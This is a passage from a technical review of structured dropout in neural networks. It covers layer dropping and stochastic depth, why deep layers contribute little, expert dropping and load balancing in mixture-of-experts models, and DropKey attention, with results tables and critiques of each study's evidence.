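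In DropHead's tests, by contrast, the falling schedule did no better than no dropping. Overfitting could explain the difference. The DropHead translation models trained on the same data many times, so dropping late in training could protect them, whereas these language models saw their data only once and had little chance to overfit. LayerSkip's rising schedule for pretraining is harder to reconcile with these results, but LayerSkip dropped far fewer layers and also trained with the early-exit loss.

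For their largest models, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues combined rising rates across layers with falling rates over time, and set very high maximum rates.

| Measure | 1.8B, no dropping | 1.8B, maximum rate 0.6 | 3.9B, no dropping | 3.9B, maximum rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation saved | 0% | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Validation loss | 1.849 | 1.836 | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Loss after skipping alternate layers | 4.260 | 2.282 | 6.446 | 2.129 |
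| Loss using the first three quarters of the layers | 3.943 | 2.329 | 3.834 | 2.143 |

When all layers were present, having dropped layers in training slightly helped the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one. The 1.8B model's loss improved, but it scored lower than the undropped model on nine of eleven benchmarks, by at most 1.4 points, and tied on the other two. An 8.2B model with a maximum drop rate of 0.99 saved 25% of the computation and reached a loss of 1.663, but there was no undropped 8.2B model to compare it with.

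The gain in robustness is much larger. When the results are converted to perplexity, skipping alternate layers raised the ordinary 3.9B model from 5.7 to about 630, but raised the model trained with dropping from 5.7 to only 8.4. The second model still tolerated missing layers even though the dropping had gradually fallen to zero by the end of training.

That tolerance depends on which layers were missing during training. Dropping every other layer made models good at skipping scattered layers but did not help them stop early. Rates that rose with depth helped more with stopping early and less with skipping. Both patterns suggest that a model learns which layers it can count on, and puts the essential work there. (Both this paper and *LayerSkip* state that LayerDrop trained with dropping on every other layer. Fan and colleagues used the every-other rule only for pruning.)

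### Stochastic depth in vision models

Vision models have continued to use layer dropping. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors for other systems to use. It has 6.7 billion parameters and 40 Transformer layers, and was trained with a layer drop rate of 0.4. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues note that the best rate for some earlier vision networks fell as their datasets grew, but DINOv3 used a high rate even though its training pool included 1.7 billion web images.

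The rule that later layers should have higher drop rates does not always hold. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) reports no advantage over using one rate for all layers. Models with more layers did need a higher rate overall. At the default rate, training became unstable beyond 18 layers, and a higher rate let performance improve up to 24. *Growing to See* (2026) also uses the same rate in every layer when it follows DINOv3's recipe. It uses no layer dropping for masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

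As with language models, training with dropped layers also makes image classifiers robust to skipping layers later. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) uses this robustness to skip layers after deployment, when a device has less computing power to spare.

### Why deep layers contribute little

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing an early layer greatly reduced accuracy, but many layers beyond the 18th could be removed individually with little effect.

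A small loss after removing a single layer can also mean that other layers compensated, so a second measure is how much each layer changes its input. This is the angle between the vectors entering different layers, divided by 180 degrees. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers had vectors within 0.2, or 36 degrees, of those in the preceding layer. In the last third of LLaMA2-13B, the distance was close to zero. These layers do little to change the vector's direction.

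Sun, Song and colleagues trace the problem to where the model normalizes its vectors. In most current language models, each attention or feed-forward part first rescales its input to a standard size, an arrangement called Pre-LN, and then adds its output to the original, unscaled vector. As a simple illustration, suppose each layer adds an independent output with a variance of 1. After 100 layers the vector has a variance of about 100, and the last layer supplied only a hundredth of it. The layer's derivative shows the same effect:

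∂y/∂x = I + (∂f/∂LN(x)) · (∂LN(x)/∂x)

I is the identity matrix. Alone, it would mean that the layer passes its input through unchanged. The second term is what the layer adds. Normalization divides by the size of x, so this term shrinks as x grows, and a deep layer, where x is large, barely changes its input.

To test this, they trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalization took place. With Pre-LN, the deep layers were easier to remove. With normalization after the addition, as in the original Transformer, removing early layers did little harm and the deep layers mattered more. Which layers contribute least therefore depends on the architecture and on any head start some layers gain during training.

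Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized vector in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ and removes nothing at random. The vector in the 16th layer is therefore a quarter of its usual size, and the variance grows more slowly with depth. In the 130M model, the variance at the last layer fell from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity improved at every size they compared, from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at one billion. When they removed single layers from the 130M model, the drop in performance varied less from layer to layer than it had without scaling, and removing deep layers hurt more.

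Later work casts doubt on how generally LayerNorm Scaling helps. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not improve the use of depth on three measures, and the paper's tests suggest that it concentrates computation in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained networks of up to 512 layers and found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256.

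It is better established that layers contribute unequally. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers used effectively stays roughly constant as models grow and does not rise for harder tasks. The models compared in the second paper usually also differ in width and training, which may be why it found no decline in that share.

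### Does layer dropping even out the contributions?

None of these experiments shows that it does. Fan and colleagues measured layer importance only in a model trained with LayerDrop, and found clear differences between layers. *LayerSkip* set out to increase the model's reliance on early layers. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues compared models trained with and without dropping, but they measured how well each performed with layers missing. A model with a few essential layers and many optional ones could also perform well on that test.

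Dropping layers might help deep layers learn. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that models used their later layers more when training began with a shallow network and gradually added layers. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues describe their falling drop rate as a random version of this process, since the average number of active layers grows during training. But their recipe also drops late layers most often, and the resulting models predict well without the last quarter of their layers. Dropping late layers so often may therefore counteract any benefit they get from the growth in active layers.

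Sun, Song and colleagues' tests could settle whether dropping layers spreads the work more evenly across them or only makes the model robust to missing layers. The experiment would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the same drop rate in every layer and one trained without dropping. It would measure how much performance falls when each layer is removed in turn, and the angle between each layer's input and output. If dropping spreads the work more evenly, the performance losses from removing different layers should be closer together relative to their average, and the angles should be larger in the deep layers. If it only makes the model robust, all the losses should shrink while the deep layers still change their input very little.

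## Dropping experts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves out most of its experts even without dropout. If it has 64 experts and each token uses two, the other 62 have no effect on that token. The router leaves out the experts it scores lowest, so it keeps sending tokens to those that already score highest. Structured dropout, by contrast, is as likely to remove the best component as the worst, which gives weaker components a chance to learn.

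### Top-k routing and routing collapse

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the sparse expert layer that language models now use. The router multiplies a token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i(x). The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities, the set T, and adds up their outputs:

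y = Σ p_i(x) · E_i(x), for the experts i in T

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Researchers first thought k had to be at least two so that the router could learn by comparing experts. *Switch Transformers* (2021) showed that a single expert per token works well. Some recent models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router.

An expert that the router doesn't select for a token gets no gradient from that token's prediction. If a few experts start with slightly higher scores, they receive more tokens, improve faster and score higher still. *MoEC* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting routing collapse, which leaves many experts hardly trained. The uneven load also wastes computing time, because the experts usually sit on different machines and the other machines have to wait for the busiest one.

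The feedback loop starts more easily with experts than with attention heads, because an expert that the router never selects gets no gradient from the prediction loss. A weak head still takes part in every calculation and gets some gradient.

### The load-balancing loss

The usual remedy is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven routing, an idea that some researchers now also apply to attention heads. For each of N experts, the term uses two numbers. The share f_i is the fraction of tokens in the batch that the router sends to expert i. The mean probability P_i is the router's probability for expert i, averaged over all tokens in the batch, including those that go elsewhere. The version in *Switch Transformers* is

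loss = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

The share f_i comes from a discrete choice, so it has no usable gradient. P_i changes smoothly with the router's weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to P_i is α · N · f_i, so training pushes an expert's probability down more strongly when its share is larger.

With four experts, an even split gives a load-balancing loss of 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, before multiplying by α. If one expert gets all the tokens with an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The coefficient α is usually about 0.01. In tests of values from 0.1 to 0.00001, a setting of 0.01 balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training loss.

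Once every expert gets the same share of tokens, the load-balancing term equals α whatever the router's probabilities are, so it gives the router no gradient. The term also doesn't depend on the experts' outputs, so an expert that outputs only zeros satisfies it as well as one that the model depends on.

### Similar names for different things

Three common terms sound like structured dropout but mean something else.

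"Expert dropout" in *Switch Transformers* is ordinary dropout at a higher rate inside the experts. It is used when fine-tuning on small datasets, and drops individual numbers at a rate of 0.4 inside experts and 0.1 elsewhere. As with attention heads, this almost never removes a whole expert. Compared with a rate of 0.1 everywhere, it raised the score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, from 84.7 to 85.2, and on news summarization from 19.1 to 19.6. The paper reports gains on four tasks, but only these two scores changed.

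"Token dropping" is a side effect of limiting each expert to a fixed number of tokens per batch, equal to an even share times a capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and a factor of 1.25, the limit is 20 tokens. Extra tokens skip the layer and continue through the residual connection. This usually affected less than 1% of tokens in the Switch models, and it depends on how many tokens are routed to an expert, not on chance.

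"Expert dropping" often means pruning experts after training. *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025), for example, uses the term for deleting the least important experts from a trained model.

### Four methods that drop experts during training

The translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced expert output masking. *Gating Dropout* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sometimes overrode the router, and Xie and colleagues removed experts from the router's options. *Sparse MoE as the New Dropout* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SMoE-Dropout, which replaces the learned router with a random one.

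| Method | What it removes | For which tokens | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert output masking | The output of an expert that the router chose | A random fraction of tokens | Less overfitting on languages with little data |
| Gating Dropout | The router's choice, or in one variant the whole expert layer | All tokens, in a random fraction of training steps | Less communication between machines, and less overfitting |
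| Cluster-level expert dropout | Experts from the router's list of candidates | Any token that would have gone to a removed expert | Less overfitting |
| SMoE-Dropout | The experts that a fixed random router scores lowest | Every token, with fewer experts removed as training goes on | Making use of all experts, and cheaper training |

None of the four methods was designed mainly to equalize load. The first three kept the load-balancing loss for that purpose.

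### Expert output masking

*No Language Left Behind* aims to build one model that translates between many languages, some of which have very little training text. Its experiments cover 53 languages and 110 translation directions, using a model with 64 experts in every other layer and two active experts per token. The extra capacity made the model overfit on the languages with the least training text.

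Expert output masking works in three steps:

1. The router chooses two experts for each token as usual.
2. For a random fraction of tokens, the layer sets the output of one or both chosen experts to zero.
3. The layer adds up what is left. If both outputs are zero, the token passes through unchanged on the residual connection.

The masking does not affect the load-balancing loss, which still counts the router's original choices. Of the four methods, this one is closest to DropHead, because it removes a component's output at random without replacing it.

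The team compared it with final output masking, which zeroes the combined output of both experts and so never removes one expert alone. The scores below are chrF++ scores, which measure character and word overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. "Rarest" means languages with fewer than 100,000 publicly available sentence pairs.

| Model | From English | From English, rarest | Into English | Between other languages |
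|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts, ordinary dropout | 43.7 | 33.1 | 54.4 | 41.9 |
| Experts, ordinary dropout | 44.3 | 32.5 | 54.4 | 41.9 |
| With expert output masking | 44.7 | 33.4 | 54.8 | 42.5 |
| With final output masking | 43.8 | 32.5 | 54.8 | 42.0 |
| With Gating Dropout | 44.4 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 42.3 |

Expert output masking did better than final output masking. The team took this as proof that masking is more useful before the outputs combine, and suggested that it keeps the two chosen experts from co-adapting. But they had tried nine combinations of dropout rates for expert output masking and only three for final output masking.

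*Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale, 2022) repeated the comparison with nine combinations for each method. Final output masking scored 44.4 from English, 55.0 into English and 42.5 between other languages. Averaged over all directions, the two methods tied at 48.4. Dropping the whole layer's output for some tokens therefore seems to work as well as removing experts individually.

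The researchers also chose the best rates using the same validation data that all these scores come from. They picked the best of three settings for the baseline and the best of nine for expert output masking, which slightly favours masking. The gain of 0.9 points on the rarest languages is more convincing than the average gain of 0.4 because it is larger.

Elbayad and colleagues tested how specialized the experts were by sending each token to two random experts instead of its best two. The more heavily regularized models lost less quality, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less specialized experts. The squared-error penalty for random removal would lead us to expect this, since it favours components that can replace one another. But quality would also drop less if the rest of the network had come to rely less on the expert layers.

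Their largest gain came from dropping all the experts at once for some tokens. They placed an ordinary feed-forward network beside the experts, with a learned gate that mixes the two outputs. During training they closed the gate to the experts for a random 20% of tokens, which then used only the ordinary network. Compared with the same design without random closing, the score for translating out of English rose from 44.6 to 46.2, and the score on the rarest languages rose from 33.1 to 35.7. The size of this gain is uncertain, though, because the *No Language Left Behind* team had searched over the same dropout rates for this design, and that team's best model reached only 44.8.

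### Gating Dropout

When experts sit on different machines, every expert layer has to send tokens across the network and bring the results back. To measure how much this slows training, Liu and colleagues removed the exchange. Training then ran 12% faster on eight graphics processors and 94% faster on 128.

Gating Dropout leaves out the exchange only some of the time:

1. At each training step, one machine makes a random draw and sends the result to all the others.
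2. With probability p, every token stays on its own machine and goes to an expert there, whatever the router prefers.
3. Otherwise, tokens travel to their chosen experts as usual.

Each training step uses one draw for all tokens, because skipping the exchange saves time only if every machine skips it together. The method needs no rescaling, since each token still gets an expert's output. A variant called Gate-Expert-Drop skips the expert layer in step 2, which makes it a form of layer dropping. Liu and colleagues used p = 0.3 for the basic method and 0.2 for the variant.

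| Method | Tokens per second, 10-language data | BLEU, 10-language data | Hours to reach a BLEU of 24.60 | BLEU, 50-language data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 129,000 | 24.60 | 69 | 28.63 |
| Gating Dropout | 143,000 | 25.06 | 41 | 29.22 |
| Gate-Expert-Drop | 150,000 | 25.12 | 29 | 28.85 |

The variant saved training time mainly by needing fewer steps. It processed tokens only 16% faster than the baseline but reached the baseline's final score in less than half as many steps.

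Liu and colleagues think the scores improve because unfamiliar tokens force each expert to learn more general skills and rely less on the router. The variant helps test this, because its experts never see unfamiliar tokens. On the smaller dataset it gained slightly more than the basic method, 0.52 BLEU against 0.46, so general skills cannot be the whole explanation there. On the larger dataset the basic method gained much more, 0.59 BLEU against 0.22. Liu and colleagues suspect that skipping experts regularizes too strongly when data is plentiful, but exposure to unfamiliar tokens could also explain the difference.

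The dropout rate has to stay low. In an early test of the variant, a rate of 0.2 worked best, and at 0.5 the model scored 0.23 BLEU below the baseline. Liu and colleagues suggested varying the rate during training, since trying different experts might matter most early on, but left this for future work.

### Dropping experts within clusters

Xie and colleagues started from a different problem, which is that each expert receives fewer and less varied tokens as the number of experts grows. On English–German translation, BLEU fell from 30.81 with 32 experts to 30.21 with 128.

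One method first adds a clustering loss, which makes the routing probabilities of neighbouring experts more similar, so that each cluster of experts receives similar tokens. It then removes a fixed share of the experts in every cluster from those the router can choose. A token whose best expert has been removed goes to the best one that remains, which should be a similar expert from the same cluster.

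In this design, when an expert is dropped, another expert processes the token and trains on it. This spreads training more directly than zeroing an output does.

Clustering the experts helped more than dropping them. With 64 experts, the clustering loss raised BLEU from 30.59 to 32.21, and dropping half the experts in each cluster raised it to 32.50. On GLUE, dropout raised the average from 88.25 to 88.41. Xie and colleagues also tried dropping experts at random from the whole layer, regardless of cluster.

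| Share of experts dropped | BLEU, dropped within clusters | BLEU, dropped from the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.21 | 32.21 |
| 25% | 32.32 | 31.88 |
| 50% | 32.50 | 31.53 |
| 75% | 32.02 | 29.73 |

Dropping experts from the whole layer is the simplest form of structured expert dropout, but it hurt performance at every rate. Xie and colleagues explain that it can remove all the suitable experts at once, so that a token goes to an unsuitable one and disrupts that expert's training. With clusters of eight experts, however, this should be rare at the lower rates. The chance that a whole cluster is dropped is at most about 10% at a dropout rate of 75%, 0.4% at 50%, and one in 65,000 at 25%. Yet BLEU already fell by 0.33 at 25%. Perhaps the experts in a cluster were less interchangeable than intended, and fewer than eight of them suited any one token. This would fit their finding that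 routing probabilities within a cluster still differed at test time.

Too much similarity between experts also hurt performance. Clusters of 16 experts lowered BLEU to 29.98, below the score of the model without clusters. Xie and colleagues had warned that very similar experts together contribute little more than a single expert.

### SMoE-Dropout

Chen and colleagues began with an ordinary Transformer rather than a mixture-of-experts model. By "collapse" they mean that many parameters or experts are redundant, not that the router favours a few. Their method has three steps:

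1. Split each large feed-forward network into N smaller ones of equal size, which become the experts.
2. Add a router with random weights that never change. Each token goes to the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Raise k steadily during training, so that at test time the model can use all N experts.

With 16 experts, the share of experts left out for each token falls from 75% when k = 4 to 25% when k = 12. This resembles the falling layer-drop rates of Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, which also worked best in their tests.

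Ordinary dropout makes a new random draw at every step, but SMoE-Dropout randomly draws the router's weights only once. A token's experts then change only when k rises or training changes the token's vector. An expert can therefore depend on mostly the same other experts for mostly the same tokens, which ordinary dropout would prevent.

The table gives prediction error in bits per character, where lower is better. "Random pairs" is THOR, an earlier method that picks two experts at random for each input and trains them to make similar predictions.

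| Training method | Transformer-XL | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with ordinary dropout | 1.162 | 7.655 | 8.090 |
| Learned router, all experts active | 1.190 | 7.754 | 8.429 |
| Random pairs, all experts active | 1.311 | 7.643 | 8.078 |
| SMoE-Dropout, half the experts active | 1.178 | 7.637 | 6.769 |
| SMoE-Dropout, all experts active | 1.149 | 7.629 | 6.549 |

SMoE-Dropout did best in every column, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Guessing evenly among 256 characters would give 8 bits per character, so if the BERT and RoBERTa figures are per character, those models had learned very little. In that case, the main evidence is a gain of about 1% on Transformer-XL, a language model with only four layers in this test. The comparison also disadvantages the learned router, which had trained with a fixed number of active experts and then had to use all of them.

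The savings in training time depend on the baseline too. Chen and colleagues report savings of up to 37% relative to concrete dropout, a slower variant that learns its own drop rates. Compared with ordinary dropout, a training step was 2% faster for Transformer-XL, 9% for BERT and 5% for RoBERTa.

The clearest finding is that when k rose during training, the model improved steadily as more experts became active at test time. With k fixed, the model no longer improved steadily, and using all the experts made predictions worse. SMoE-Dropout also needs a large enough model. It did better than ordinary training with four or more layers and 16 experts, but worse with two layers, or with eight or fewer experts.

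The steady improvement shows that the additional experts help as a group. Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that the model uses its full capacity, but they did not measure how much each expert contributed.

### Equal load does not mean equal contribution

For a router that picks one expert per token, the average size of an expert's contribution across all tokens is

f_i × (average length of p_i(x) · E_i(x) over the tokens it receives)

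Load balancing evens out only f_i, the fraction of tokens each expert processes. Two experts can each process half the tokens while one adds vectors a hundred times as long as the other's. Vector length is also an imperfect measure of how much an expert contributes, because a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the prediction.

Using experts more evenly does not necessarily improve a model. *Build a Robust QA System with Transformer-based Mixture of Experts* (2022), a small study of question answering, found that a stronger load-balancing loss spread tokens over more experts but did not improve the answers.

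Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more striking case in models with 60 billion and 180 billion parameters. Each expert layer had 768 experts plus a shared one, and each token used eight of the 768. They replaced the load-balancing loss with a newer method that adds a small adjustable bonus to each expert's score, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for busy ones. In the lowest layers, the experts' weights shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size, even though training loss, validation loss and load all looked normal. Masking all 768 experts in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

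Dead experts still receive tokens but add almost nothing to the output. Each expert multiplies its input by two matrices in parallel, multiplies the two results together, and then applies a third matrix. If the weights in all three matrices shrink to a tenth of their size, the expert's output shrinks to roughly a thousandth.

Masking sometimes causes only a small loss because later parts compensate, as happens with attention heads. That is less likely here because the shrunken weights left little output to replace. The shared expert also stayed in place and kept a normal size, so the layer could still contribute.

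Comparing experts within a layer cannot reveal this failure, because all 768 faded together. Jin and colleagues traced it to competition between layers. If later layers learn to predict well without the early experts' output, those experts get very small gradients.

The Adam optimizer then makes the problem worse. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and a typical gradient size of 10⁻¹⁰, this constant makes the update about a hundred times smaller. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, continues at full strength. Adam did not break the feedback loop for these experts, although it was an open question whether it would for attention heads.

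Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² or switching to Muon, an optimizer that updates whole matrices at once, kept the weights at a normal size. But scores on downstream tasks did not improve to match. An expert can therefore have a normal load and normal weights and still be of little use.

It did help to train the early layer on an objective that later layers could not meet for it. Jin and colleagues added a temporary loss that trained the first expert layer to predict the next token directly, much like the early-exit loss in *LayerSkip*. In the 180-billion-parameter model, they used this loss for only the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse, improved load balance, and raised accuracy by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro.

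This is stronger evidence than the DropHead schedules that a brief intervention early in training can have a lasting effect. The intervention involved no random removal, however, so it does not show that dropping experts early would also work. Jin and colleagues chose an unusually sparse, narrow and deep design to make the failure easier to see, but they also report collapsed layers in the open models MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, so the problem is not confined to their design.

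In some layers of Kimi-K3, another open model, the balancing bonus overrode the router's top-ranked expert for more than 70% of tokens, and occasionally promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th.

### Measuring the importance of an expert

A direct way to measure an expert's contribution is to remove it, but the result depends on what replaces it. Nothing replaces a removed attention head, but when an expert is removed, the router usually sends its tokens to the next-best expert. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) therefore defines the pruning error as the distance between the layer's output before removal and its output after this rerouting.

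Removing experts one at a time can understate their contribution, as it does for attention heads when other heads can compensate for the loss. So the paper searches for a set of experts to remove together instead of ranking them individually.

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) treats which experts to remove and what to replace them with as separate choices, and finds that the scale of the weights given to the surviving experts when their outputs are summed also matters. An expert's importance therefore depends partly on the pruning method.

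In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, the measures that best identified removable experts used both the weights and the model's response to real tokens. Models that had lost half or more of their experts still performed well when given worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned further. Removing experts left the load uneven across the remaining ones, but a small amount of fine-tuning rebalanced it.

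### Varying the number of active experts

Most mixture-of-experts models are trained with a fixed number of active experts, k, and perform poorly with other values. Chen and colleagues cite an image classifier that was trained with one active expert and lost 20 to 30% of its accuracy when seven or more were active. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to fix this by varying which experts take part in training. Some of these methods are closer to dropout than others.

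*Elastic MoE* (2025) attributes the failure to pairs of experts that were never active together in training. If a model trains with k = 2 and runs with k = 8, a token's third- and seventh-ranked experts are active together only at test time. The method forms a pool of high-scoring experts for each token and trains different combinations of them. This comes closest to dropout, because a combination can leave out one of the token's best experts when the pool is larger than the number of experts chosen.

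*Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) varies only the number of active experts while further training a model with 96 experts per layer on 80 billion tokens. This training always drops the lowest-ranked experts, so a token's top expert is always active and is sometimes the only one. That should make the experts' contributions to any given token less equal.

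*Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes a smaller change, using between six and ten experts in training instead of always eight. The average benchmark score rose from 30.57 to 31.41. To find the source of the gain, the researchers swapped only the routers of the two trained models. The model trained with a varying number of experts fell only to 31.29, and the model trained with eight rose only to 30.86, so most of the gain was in the experts and the rest of the network. The top six experts for each token were always present, so this is not dropout in the usual sense either.

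Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, restrict the experts for whole documents. They wanted users to be able to load only the experts for one subject, such as mathematics, and save memory. For each training document, the method does the following:

1. It averages the router's probabilities over all the document's tokens.
2. It draws a pool size d at random, between 8 and the total number of experts the router can choose from.
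3. It keeps the d experts with the highest averages, and each token uses the best ones in that pool.

The usual load-balancing loss makes it harder for each document to use only a few experts, because it pushes the tokens from even a small set of documents to spread over all the experts. Wang and colleagues therefore computed the balance over many more documents at once, so that each document can use few experts while all the experts are still used overall.

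The random pool size is the part that most resembles dropout, and an experiment isolates its effect. The table shows MMLU accuracy for models with different numbers of experts left at test time.

| Pool size in training | 8 left | 16 left | 32 left | 64 left | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random, from 8 to 128 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

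When trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts, the model did worse with all its experts than with a quarter of them. Randomizing the pool size removed this problem and improved the score at every number of experts. However, the experts dropped are those least suited to the document, so the remaining experts never have to work without the best-suited ones.

The final model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The full model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than a standard one on four of five measures, though Wang and colleagues describe it as matching the standard model. With a quarter of the experts, chosen separately for each subject, it lost about one point on subject tests, while the standard model lost about ten.

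The standard model used most of its experts for each document and broke down when three quarters of them were missing, while EMO used only a few for each document and kept working. Making a model robust to missing experts can conflict with dividing the work evenly among them.

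## Dropping keys before the softmax

Even when a model uses all its heads, layers and experts, it can rely too heavily on a few input tokens. To counter this, some researchers hide random tokens from the attention calculation during training. *DropKey for Vision Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does this in image models, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Its main change is to apply dropout before the softmax instead of after it.

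### Why the place of the dropout matters

Ordinary attention dropout comes after the softmax. The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the usual form as Dropout(softmax(S))V, where S holds the scores. Dropout zeroes some of the attention weights and scales up the rest, so the weights rarely sum to one.

DropKey instead adds −10¹² to randomly chosen scores before the softmax. The exponentials of these scores are then zero, so their keys get no weight. The softmax divides the full weight among the other keys, so no rescaling is needed.

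Suppose a query has four keys with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and p = 0.2.

| Key dropped | Ordinary dropout | Sum | DropKey | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 |
| The largest | 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.375 | 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 |
| One small key | 0.875, 0, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.778, 0, 0.111, 0.111 | 1 |
| Average over all draws | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.60, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 1 |

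When the key with the largest weight is dropped, ordinary dropout leaves the query with a mixture of the other three values whose total weight is small, while DropKey rescales their weights to sum to 1. Unlike ordinary dropout, however, DropKey does not keep every weight correct on average. Under DropKey, the largest weight averages 0.60 in training but is 0.7 at test time, when no keys are dropped.

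The paper's formula uses −∞ where its code uses −10¹². The difference matters only if a query loses all its keys. The softmax is then undefined with −∞, while the code gives every key the same weight. With hundreds of patches, a query practically never loses all its keys. In a language model that reads from left to right, however, the first token can attend only to itself, so it would lose its only key with probability p.

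### Does DropKey penalize peaks?

Li and colleagues argue that DropKey lowers the peaks in attention. If w_j is the weight of key j, v_j its value and m_j its mask, the average output is

E[output] = Σ c_j w_j v_j, with c_j = E[ m_j / Σ_k m_k w_k ]

They prove that c_j is smaller for keys with larger weights. If two keys both survive, the softmax scales them up by the same factor. If only one survives, its weight is divided by the sum of the surviving weights, which is larger when the survivor is the heavier key, so the heavier key is scaled up less. In the example, with the other two small keys present, the sum is 0.9 if the heavy key survives and 0.3 if the small one does. Averaged over all draws, c is about 0.86 for the heavy key and 1.33 for the small ones.

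The proof is correct, but it is about average weights during training, and the model can adapt to those. If a task needs an average weight of 0.7 on one key, the model could learn a weight of 0.85, which DropKey would lower to 0.7 on average. Attention would then be sharper at test time, not smoother.

Their other argument is a feedback loop like the one researchers suspect among heads. They treat the weights and values as free parameters that together must produce a target vector. The gradient for a value is proportional to its weight, so the values of heavily weighted patches improve faster, which raises their weights further. In a real model, though, all patches share the matrices that produce weights and values, and the important patch changes from image to image. The derivation also contains no dropout, so it shows only how a few patches could dominate, and they rely on the factor c_j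 to prevent this.

Li and colleagues tested whether trained attention becomes smoother by measuring the entropy of the class token's attention, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. The class token is an extra token that collects information for classifying the image. DropKey raised the entropy more than ordinary dropout did, and higher drop rates raised it further, so the model did not cancel the smoothing by learning sharper weights. The effect was modest, with all values between 30 and 33.

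Ordinary dropout also raised the entropy, even though it leaves the average weights unchanged, so c_j cannot fully explain the increase. Another possible cause, suggested by the squared-error penalty for random removal, is that the output varies less from draw to draw when no single key supplies most of it. This holds whether keys are dropped before or after the softmax.

An earlier version of the paper, *DropKey* (2022), also tests accuracy when patches are missing from the image. On CIFAR-100, T2T-19 scored 80.1% with DropKey and 78.4% with no dropout, a lead of 1.7 points. The lead grew to 2.7 points with half the patches removed (75.8% against 73.1%) and to 4.5 points with 90% removed (32.7% against 28.2%). In the larger T2T-24 it changed less steadily, from 1.5 points on whole images to 2.8 with 30% of the patches removed, 1.6 with half removed and 6.0 with 90% removed. With up to half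 the patches missing, most of DropKey's lead was already present on whole images.

### What it means to drop a key

DropKey makes a separate random draw for every pair of query and key. Dropping a key therefore hides one patch from one query in one layer, although the name suggests that the key disappears for the whole training step. With 196 patches and a drop rate of 0.3, the chance that every query loses the same key is about 10⁻¹⁰². The patch's information always reaches the next layer, both through other queries and through its own residual connection. This makes the method closer to ordinary dropout than to the removal of whole components.

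In *DropAttention*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019) had already tried both versions on text. Their element variant chooses which keys to drop separately for each query, while their column variant drops a token for all queries at once. Both set the dropped weights to zero after the softmax, then divide each query's remaining weights by their sum. In the four-key example, this gives 0, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.333, the same weights as DropKey.

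Their experiments directly test whether the weights need to sum to one. On six text classification datasets, the column variant raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points when they renormalized the weights, but by only 0.1 with the usual division by 1 − p. They used the same settings, the best they found, for both kinds of rescaling, which probably favours renormalization. The column variant beat the element variant on all six datasets.

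In English–German translation, the element variant did better than the other variant in five of the six combinations of drop rate and window size. Both variants beat the baseline of 27.30 BLEU in every combination, by 0.57 to 1.02 BLEU. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues got no gain from ordinary attention dropout in their DropHead experiments.

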